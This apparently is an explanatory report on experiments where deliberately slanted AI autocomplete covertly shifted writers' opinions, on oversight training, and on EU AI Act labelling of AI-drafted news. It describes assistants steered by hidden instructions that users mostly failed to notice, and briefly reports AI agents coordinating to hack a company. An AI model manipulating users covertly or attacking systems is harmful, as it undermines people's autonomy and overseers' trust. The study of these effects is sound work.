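Haste probably explains some of this, since participants earned $1.50 for the task and accepting a suggestion was quicker than thinking about what to write. On a scale from −1 (critical) to 1 (favourable), the assistant shifted the posts of people who wrote for less than 160 seconds by 0.38 points, but it also shifted the posts of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20 points. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the assistant,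 so most did not just accept whatever it suggested.

The assistant also seemed to affect what people thought. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written without an assistant. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers had not asked for people's opinions beforehand, because stating an opinion might have committed people to it. They therefore could not measure how much each person's opinion had changed.

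Few people noticed the slant. When the assistant's suggestions matched their own views, only 10 per cent called them unbalanced. When the suggestions opposed their views, 30 per cent did, but more than half still called them balanced and reasonable.

### Testing, the death penalty and fracking

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues filled several of these gaps in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total, and preregistered both by filing their plans before collecting the data.

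In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote without help, and others got suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. A third group had no auto-completion but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. The researchers included this group because suggestions might change people's minds simply by telling them something new.

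Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who had used auto-completion ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who had written alone, on a scale from 1 ("no") through 3 ("not sure") to 5 ("yes"). This average could mean that half the writers moved one step and the rest did not move, or that a few people changed their minds completely.

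The list of arguments had a weaker effect than auto-completion, so new information alone cannot explain all of auto-completion's effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that auto-completion works partly by leading people to put the biased views into their own writing. Attention may also play a part, since a reader can skim a list, but a suggestion appears at the cursor while the writer is thinking about that sentence.

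The most relevant result for control is that opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of people who did not accept a single suggested word. These people may have differed from the rest to begin with, but that probably makes the effect look smaller than it was. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so the people who refused everything here probably included a larger share of opponents of testing.

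The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, suggested text with a liberal or conservative position, depending on the topic. For example, when one participant typed "In my view", it suggested text saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who used the assistant moved from their earlier opinion towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not.

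Again, most people did not notice the slant in the suggestions. Science News reports that about three-quarters of those who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

### How suggestions influence people who refuse them

*Reactive Writers*, by Bhat and three colleagues, offers an explanation. They asked 19 people to write about social media with a similar slanted assistant, then interviewed them right afterwards. Each person watched a replay of their own session, and the interviewer paused it to ask what they had been thinking or planning to write at that moment.

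People usually began by drawing on their own experience, such as friendships made during the pandemic. But when they paused to work out the next point, a finished sentence appeared, and they started considering whether they agreed with it. One said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing, because people respond to suggested ideas before they have finished forming their own.

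Agreeing with a suggestion was a weak test of whether it belonged in the text. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but the assistant kept suggesting text about fake news, mental health and harassment. The participant accepted these suggestions because they "weren't wrong". All three problems are real, so each decision was reasonable, but together they shifted the text away from what the participant had meant to write. Two other participants checked the first few suggestions carefully, found nothing to object to, and then began pressing tab without reading to the end.

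Refusing a suggestion did not always return writers to their original plan. One participant, who was critical of social media, got a series of favourable suggestions and felt provoked into arguing against them. The opinions were the participant's own, but the assistant influenced which points they argued about. Another participant, a trained writer, typed as fast as possible so that no suggestions would appear.

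Participants still felt in control because they could reject or rewrite anything. One participant saw in the replay that the text had moved away from an originally neutral position, but "was fine with it" because they could have taken back any suggestion.

Bhat and colleagues checked whether the same thing happened on a larger scale by analysing the logs of 1,291 people from the earlier social media experiment. They used a language model to sort the suggestions and the writing into 20 topics. With the critical assistant, addiction and distraction made up 18.6 per cent of the suggestions and 14.5 per cent of the finished text.

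Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that a person's text covered it. When the researchers counted only what people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. For example, if 20 per cent of people would have typed something about loneliness without seeing a suggestion on it, about 29 per cent would do so after seeing one.

These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because an assistant continues what the writer has begun, and someone already writing about loneliness is more likely to see suggestions about it. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without one, and those with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections. But these comparisons include text that people accepted from the assistant,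 so the evidence that suggestions change what people type themselves is less certain. The interviews do support such an effect, as do the changed opinions of people who accepted no suggestions.

Reading the suggestions also used up much of the time they saved. On average, people with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it, but they saved only about 20 of the 269 seconds that people needed without help. A proportional saving would have been more than 80 seconds.

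These findings don't establish why people's opinions changed. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer what they believe from their own text. The assistant's arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that arguments gradually persuaded their participants, because the posts favored the assistant's view from the first sentence and did not favor it more strongly later.

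### When warnings help

In the second *Science Advances* experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others right after. Neither measure reduced the shift in opinion. "Nothing helped", said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The team had expected the warnings to work because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation.

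Warnings did help in a different task. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to imagine they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour decided the diagnosis. In the first experiment, 175 students classified 60 pictures with advice from an AI that made systematic errors, then 25 more pictures on their own.

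Students who were told that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time were less likely to follow its bad advice than students who were told that it was right 80 per cent of the time. They were also less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in a third, people who got both a warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

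The two sets of results are compatible if a warning mainly prompts people to check. In the tissue task, they could look at the cells on the screen and see which colour was more common. A writer who checks whether the death penalty violates the constitution will find a serious argument that many people accept. The bias lies in the arguments the assistant never suggests, and she cannot find those by examining the ones it does. She could respond to the warning by refusing more suggestions, but the people who refused them all in the first experiment changed their opinions anyway.

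The kind of warning may matter too. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a survey experiment about economic misconceptions, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. People can treat a biased chatbot they are talking to as an opponent and discount what it tells them, but that may be harder when its words appear in the middle of their own sentence. A label that only identifies text as AI-generated doesn't tell readers what is wrong with it, and seems to do little even for ordinary messages. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested such labels on messages about four policies, including geoengineering and the salaries of college athletes.

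### Would an ordinary assistant do this?

The researchers built all these assistants to be biased. Jakesch and colleagues wanted to know what a strongly opinionated model could do, and they had to add a second instruction to stop it from following the writer. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, so it probably follows the writer more and pushes less consistently in one direction. It may still favour some views, because a model can pick up opinions from its training text without anyone intending it. Someone who wants a biased assistant can easily make one, since two short hidden instructions were enough.

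Each person in the experiments also did only one short writing session. The opinion shift might fade within a day, or it might grow if someone used the same assistant at work for a year. Naaman told Science News that it takes only "20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change the outcome of an election. That is a reason to study the effect, but the experiments did not test whether a changed opinion on fracking lasts until election day or changes anyone's vote.

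People can also have good intentions when they bias an assistant. UChicago Data Science Institute's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment that used AI suggestions to counter stereotypes about women at work. As a side effect, participants were less likely to say they would enjoy working with the woman in question. Writers may not know that the suggestions are designed to influence them, even when most people would approve of the aim.

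### An assistant that makes language mistakes

A spelling mistake is much easier to see than a missing argument, so writers have a better chance of rejecting a suggestion that contains one. In the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, participants pressed the tab key when they wanted help and saw up to five suggestions. Two of every five suggestions each contained exactly one spelling or grammar mistake inserted by the software, so someone who chose without looking would have picked a flawed one about 40 per cent of the time.

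The table compares people who watched a four-minute video on using the assistant with people who watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it works.

| | Learned how to use it | Also learned how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, out of 5 | 3.88 | 4.38 |
| Accepted suggestions that contained a planted mistake | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |
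| Tone and style of the letter, out of 5 | 4.17 | 4.04 |
| Native English speakers | 67% | 42% |

Both groups did much better than the 40 per cent expected from choosing blindly, so people were refusing some suggestions. One participant said they felt less inclined to choose suggestions with errors, and another accepted a flawed suggestion and then removed the mistake. Even so, the grammar checker Grammarly found about five problems per 300 words in the letters of those who had learned only how to use the assistant. It found significantly more in the other group's letters, roughly two more per 300 words if both groups' letters varied by about the same amount.

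The result is less certain than it looks. The difference in the share of accepted suggestions with mistakes could be due to chance (p = 0.084). The difference per 300 words was significant, but not after the researchers adjusted for native language. Fewer people in the better-informed group were native speakers, and people writing in a second language may find a wrong verb ending harder to spot. The researchers did not report the same adjustment for the problems that Grammarly found. The difference in ease of use was also not significant under the stricter test they used because they had asked several such questions.

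Another reason for caution is that the result of the eight-person pilot, which the researchers used to decide how many participants to recruit, was in the opposite direction. The main experiment is much better evidence because it had six times as many people. But its result was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, so somebody should repeat it before anyone concludes that explanations do harm. It is stronger evidence that explanations don't reliably make people better at catching mistakes than it is that they do harm.

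The two groups' letters did not differ significantly in relevance, flow or tone. An applicant with 20 minutes to write might reasonably focus on the content and risk a few grammar mistakes, although an employer may judge those mistakes more harshly.

### Why an explanation might not help

The longer video explained that the software filters the model's suggestions before showing them, which may have encouraged the overtrust that Rismani and colleagues suspect. Of the people who watched it, 79 per cent correctly answered a question about this filtering, compared with 21 per cent of the others. The filter removes duplicates and blocked content, but a viewer could easily assume that it also removes mistakes, when the software actually added them.

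The extra five minutes of video may also have made people less attentive. Five of the 24 people who watched the longer version did not correctly answer a quiz question about whether the assistant relied on AI, while everyone in the other group answered it correctly. Later interviews showed that everyone knew it was an AI system, so those five had probably misread the question and may have overlooked wrong verbs too.

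Knowing how a machine works helps people oversee some other systems. Rismani and colleagues cite research showing that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding it when it behaves unsafely. For example, a driver who knows that the sensor can lose the car ahead on a sharp bend might be ready to brake there. In the cover-letter experiment, the software chose at random which suggestions to spoil, so participants could not have used knowledge of language models to work out which ones to distrust, and had to read each one closely.

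Real models' mistakes follow patterns. The models may be more reliable on common facts than on obscure ones, and they have no information about a parcel's latest delay unless somebody gives them the record. Explaining these weaknesses to users might help more than explaining how the software generates and filters suggestions.

### Training people to oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act requires human supervision of AI in high-impact areas, but Vicente and Matute point out that current attempts at legislation do not define what competencies the supervisors will need. In the cover-letter experiment, participants who had learned how the assistant works accepted more flawed suggestions than those who knew less. A company that trains its staff in how language models work, and tests them on it, therefore might not be preparing them to catch mistakes.

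The tissue experiments suggest that it is more useful to tell people plainly how often the system is wrong. A clerk has a better reason to look closely if she is told "One in five of these suggestions contains a mistake" than if she is given a correct account of how the model predicts the next word. The figure has to be accurate for the work she does, since an assistant that rarely makes grammar mistakes may often get delivery dates wrong.

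Practice with planted errors might also help, if people learn afterwards which ones they missed. Doctors who send a faulty AI draft may never find out about the error, and neither may writers who use auto-complete. A trainer could show a clerk the four wrong dates she accepted last week, which she would not learn from the software or her own experience. These experiments did not test such practice, and people may check more carefully when they know that somebody has planted mistakes.

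Training of this kind would help less against an assistant that favours one side, because the trainer can mark a wrong date as an error but can't do the same for a true sentence about cyberbullying. Writers would have to learn to check the text as a whole. They could compare a finished draft with the points they had meant to make, or with what people wrote on the same subject without an assistant.

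### What refusing a suggestion cannot do

Suppose a shop clerk uses an auto-complete assistant to write notices about late parcels. When she types "Your order is running late", it suggests bad weather, a busy season or thanks for the customer's patience. It never suggests that the customer can cancel and get a refund. The clerk looks up the weather, rejects the busy season because it is May, and puts in the right delivery date. Every sentence in her notice is true, but the customer doesn't learn about the refund because the clerk was busy judging the suggestions and didn't think of it.

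She can catch the wrong date by comparing it with the carrier's record, then reject it and type the right one. Being able to reject suggestions doesn't protect her in the same way when the assistant leaves a subject out. If it offers only true statements that suit the shop, she can reject every false statement and still end up with a notice that suits the shop.

The clerk can keep the assistant from influencing her choice of subject by choosing it before the assistant suggests anything. Naaman asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows "the seed [of the idea] is mine". The clerk could also keep a short list of what every late-parcel notice must contain, including the right to a refund, and check each notice against it.

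Designers can help by changing when and where suggestions appear. Bhat and colleagues propose showing them at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear, and putting new ideas in a less prominent place, such as a sidebar. Designers can also have the tool wait until the writer asks, as the cover-letter assistant did. But people most often asked it for suggestions when they did not know what to say next, which is when a suggestion has the most influence on what they write about.

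Auto-completion normally lets the writer steer. If she starts a sentence about refunds, the model will probably help her finish it. But whoever runs the assistant can also weaken this control. The researchers did this by inserting their second instruction just before each writer's latest sentence. Participants could not see that instruction, and the only sign of it was that the assistant kept returning to its own side of the argument.

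## News drafted by AI and the European rule on editorial control

Readers usually cannot tell from a news article whether AI wrote it or whether anybody checked it. Under Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to write or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that they used it. Publishers are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The copyright test does not depend on either condition.

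The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. An amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, according to the law firm Cooley, but it did not postpone this one. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that, within Article 50, the amendment delayed only the requirement for AI companies to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December to add them.

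Publishers that break the rule risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National authorities enforce the rule, and anyone affected can complain to them.

### Which texts need a label

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the rule, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what it means. A text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of people can read it, even if they have to pay. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety and economic developments that people might debate.

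If a newspaper uses AI to summarize its own article about a town council decision, the summary needs a label unless somebody reviews it, even though a person wrote the article. An AI-written fantasy novel does not need a label, and neither does a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

The clerk's notice about a late parcel is private correspondence, so the shop need not disclose that AI wrote it. If the shop posts on its website an AI-written warning that a toy has a part children could swallow, the rule applies because the warning concerns consumer safety. The clerk can then either label the warning as AI-written or check it properly.

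Publishers outside the EU have the same duty if they foresee that people in the EU will read their AI-written text, but not if the text reaches EU readers through channels they could not foresee or control.

### What counts as review

A publisher needs human review or editorial control, but does not need both. The Commission defines human review as the "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people who know the subject and can judge it professionally. They must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible person, such as an editor-in-chief, actually uses the power to approve, change or reject a text because of what it says.

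Correcting spelling or grammar is not enough, nor is a quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the substance. An editorial policy does not count by itself, nor do automated checks. In one of the Commission's examples of failure, a second AI system reviews and edits an article before a human editor superficially checks its grammar.

This definition fits the portal experiment, in which doctors edited some faulty drafts but left the error in. An editor who checks every figure in an article against its source has reviewed it, even if they change nothing, but rewriting the opening to make it livelier may not count as review.

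The exemption also stops applying if AI changes the substance of a text after the editor has approved it. If the clerk checks her toy warning and then asks a model to shorten it, she has to check the new version or add a label. This rule is sensible because models asked to paraphrase or simplify a text can state a possibility as a fact.

The second condition is editorial responsibility. A named person, a function such as the editorial board, or the publishing company must bear ultimate legal responsibility for the text, and readers must be able to find the contact details easily.

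### What publishers have to record

Publishers can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drew up. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission reports that about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July. The Commission accepted the code as adequate on 8 July, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). But Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, points out that signing does not guarantee compliance and that much will depend on how national authorities assess it.

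Media companies that follow editorial standards under media law can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a written policy that names who holds editorial responsibility and outlines the review procedures and the staff assigned to them. They do not have to record individual reviews.

An authority that questions a particular article may therefore find a policy and a responsible editor but no evidence that anybody read the article. But requiring a record for every article would burden small publishers, and detailed records could expose journalists' confidential sources, which the code says it must not endanger. The policy still has some value as evidence, because an authority can compare the number of assigned reviewers with the number of articles they are supposed to have reviewed.

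### A newsroom that nobody checks before publication

*Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes outlets that have built their work around AI from the start. A database of AI projects in journalism lists about 30 such outlets worldwide. Some have editors review every story, while others leave almost everything to the software.

The Italian site Redazione Zero is highly automated. Every morning, two AI agents, one using an Anthropic model and the other an OpenAI model, independently gather news. The system selects stories and writes them according to a public charter, and separate AI verifiers check the facts and can block an article. The publisher wrote the rules but does not select, review or approve any stories before they appear. He told Kahn that the system takes the decisions and that "the consequences are borne by me".

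He has accepted responsibility, but nobody has reviewed the text. Automated checks and a charter do not count as review, so Redazione Zero has to label its articles on matters of public interest. The Act exempts a publisher only if a human has reviewed the text and someone has accepted responsibility for it. The code of practice is less clear, because it describes the texts that need a label as those with neither human review nor anyone responsible for them. Read literally, that would leave out Redazione Zero's articles.

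The publisher has considerable power to steer the system. The charter bans crime and court reporting, medical advice, and information on doses. These bans keep the system away from subjects where a mistake could ruin somebody's reputation or health. They don't prevent a wrong figure in an article on the budget, which the publisher can correct only after readers have seen it.

RuntimeWire, an American site, has more human involvement. Its founder is also its editor-in-chief, and every article carries his name. In 2026 he read the transcript of a conference talk and noticed that OpenAI was disclosing how its AI agents had coordinated to hack the AI company Hugging Face. He gave the transcript to his system, which compared it with official material and earlier records of the incident. He decided that the disclosure was newsworthy and the evidence strong enough. The first version of the article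 appeared about six minutes after he supplied the transcript, three hours before the magazine *Wired* published its story.

Six minutes may be enough to review one story if the editor knows the subject and has the main source in front of him. He probably met the Commission's standard for editorial control if he compared the article with the transcript himself. Relying mainly on the system's automated check that the facts matched does not count. He also decides in advance which stories the system may publish automatically, and those would need a label wherever the European rule applies.

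### Fifty-two articles in a day

The business site Quartz appears to work differently, with one person producing many of its articles. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one reporter's name on 8 October 2026. Their subjects included the stock market, energy, cybersecurity, AI drug research and the best dog breeds for children. Waugh puts the reporter's output at around 20,000 words a day and says it is mostly rewritten from other sources.

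Some evidence suggests that AI wrote the articles. A detection tool classified two of them as entirely AI-generated and another as mostly AI-generated. Hobson (2026) notes in *Quartz after the obituary* that such tools cannot establish for certain how somebody wrote an article, and that the number of articles is little guide to their accuracy. But the number does limit how much time one person could have spent on each.

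Producing 52 articles in an eight-hour day without breaks leaves 9.2 minutes for each. That has to cover finding the story, reading the source, instructing the AI, checking the draft, writing a headline and publishing the result. The articles average about 385 words, so reading one takes 1.6 minutes at 240 words a minute. Reading a 600-word source takes another 2.5 minutes. That leaves about five minutes for everything else.

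Participants in the InkSync experiment took an average of 44 seconds to check a claim. If the reporter worked at that speed and spent all the remaining time on checks, the number of checks per article would vary with the day's output as follows.

| Articles in eight hours | Minutes for each | Minutes left after reading source and draft | Checks that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.0 | 43.9 | 60 |
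| 25 | 19.2 | 15.1 | 21 |
| 52 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 7 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 1 |

Halving the output roughly triples the number of checks, because each article takes the same time to read however many there are. A short article about a company's results might contain 15 names, dates and figures. Checking them all would take 11 minutes, which is more than the reporter has for the whole article. In Lijo's model of checking time, the reader decides how long to look for errors, but a target of 50 articles a day largely determines that time in advance.

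These figures are rough. The people in the InkSync experiment were searching the web, while a journalist with the source open could compare two numbers in a few seconds. That would show whether the rewrite matches the source, but not whether the source is right. The reporter may also have worked longer than eight hours or prepared some articles earlier, and editors may have checked the articles. But nobody can spend the whole working day reading and checking, so the table overstates the time available for both.

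### Would this meet the rule?

The Commission sets no minimum time for a review. A careful person could check a 150-word rewrite of a press release in five minutes, and an article on dog breeds may not concern a matter of public interest. It seems much less likely that one person could check the facts in all the other articles at this pace, unless most of them contained very few.

Lack of knowledge may be a bigger obstacle than lack of time. A human reviewer has to know the subject, and few people know enough about drug research, energy markets and cybersecurity to notice what is missing from articles on all three. Quartz could avoid this requirement by relying on editorial control, for which the Commission does not require subject expertise. But an editor would still have to consider each text on its merits, not just approve it quickly.

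Quartz belongs to a Canadian company, so the rule applies only if the company foresees readers in the EU, which is likely for a well-known business site that anyone can open. Waugh found no biography or email address for the reporter, but this does not break the rule, because the company can hold editorial responsibility and give its own contact details. Quartz needs to label its AI-written articles about matters of public interest unless an editor checks them. Outsiders cannot tell whether an editor does, so a European authority would have to ask.

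### The case for using AI in newsrooms

AI can produce coverage that would not otherwise exist. A tool at Reach, a British newspaper publisher, found a local story about a mill due for demolition on page 33 of a 35-page planning document, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Independent says editors using AI newsroom tools are six times more productive*. Few local papers can pay someone to read every planning document in full. Once the tool has found the story, a journalist can check it against page 33.

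A fair comparison also depends on what readers would have without the AI draft, which for a small town's planning decisions may be no article. Readers could reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of error in return for learning about a demolition while they can still object to it. This argument is weaker for rewrites, because readers could read the original article instead.

AI can also give reporters more time to gather material, as it does at Cleveland.com, a news site in Ohio with an AI desk that drafts articles. A reporter who attended a council meeting is well placed to notice if a draft gets the vote wrong. Knowing what happened is much more useful for checking a draft than general writing skill, but it helps only if the reporter reads the draft before publication.

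Quartz's newsletters appear to contain original journalism, and the company has launched a six-part investigative podcast about AI's demands on America's electricity grid. Hobson thinks revenue from routine web articles might support such work, but that filling the site with derivative text could damage the reputation that makes people want that work. He says he does not know enough about the company's finances to judge which is more likely.

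The Independent claims that editors who use its AI tools are six times more productive. According to Abu-Fadel, this refers to economic productivity, so it doesn't show whether their articles contain more or fewer mistakes.

### Does more output mean more mistakes?

Some evidence from software suggests that producing more with AI need not mean a higher rate of mistakes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, but the share that the company later reverted did not rise.

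This is a good reason not to assume that an outlet is careless because it publishes a lot. But errors are easier to catch in software than in news. Developers can run automated tests on a change before they accept it, and faulty code often fails visibly afterwards, while a wrong date in an article causes no such failure. Developers also revert only the faults they notice, just as newspapers correct only the errors that somebody reports. A low rate of corrections may mean that the articles are accurate, or that few readers know enough to complain.

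Even if the error rate stays constant, an outlet that publishes more articles will also publish more errors. Suppose 2 per cent of articles contain a serious mistake. An outlet that publishes ten articles a day makes one such mistake every five days, while one that publishes 52 makes about one a day. If the larger outlet does not employ more people to handle complaints, its mistakes will probably stay online longer.

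The best test for a newsroom would be to have somebody thoroughly check a random sample of its published articles and compare the error rate with that of articles from before it used AI. This would take far less work than checking everything, and it would find errors that readers had not reported. An outlet with a low rate could publish the result, which would be better evidence of accuracy than a statement that humans remain in charge.

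### Declaring the degree of control

The European rule gives readers little information because it requires either a label or nothing. An article without a label may be the work of a reporter who never used AI, an AI draft that an editor checked for an hour, or one that an editor approved in a minute and wrongly considered reviewed. According to the code of practice, the label indicates a text's artificial origin, not how trustworthy it is.

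According to Freshfields, the first draft of the code would have made publishers distinguish between "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" content. The final version dropped this requirement but offers optional icons that make a similar distinction. In tests with users in several EU countries, icons with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly clearer and easier to notice.

Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reproduces the instructions for the icons. The "generated" icon is for text that AI wrote in full, with no human contribution or editorial control apart from prompting. The "modified" icon is for human work that AI partly changed. Neither icon fits an AI draft in which a person changed a few sentences without checking the facts, although this must be a common way to produce an article. A publisher could use the basic icon and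 add a written explanation.

*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* sets out a finer scale, from C0 (fully human) to C4 (largely autonomous). Redazione Zero would be close to C4. An AI draft that an editor lightly changed would be C3, which falls between the two icons. Readers who knew what the grades meant would learn more from them than from a single label.

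But C3 covers careful and careless editors alike, so the grade cannot replace a statement about checking. Grades might even encourage publishers to have staff rephrase sentences instead of checking them, to get a more human grade.

Publishers would also be assessing their own level of human control. They have a reason to overstate it, and the code does not require records that would show whether they had. Software could record how long an editor had each article open, but that would be no better proof of checking than an edit.

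A short statement of what someone checked would be more useful and easier to test. Under an article about the mill, a newspaper could write: "AI drafted this article from the planning application. A reporter compared the dates and figures with the application but did not speak to the owner." Readers with the application could then check the dates themselves, and those who know the owner could see what is missing.
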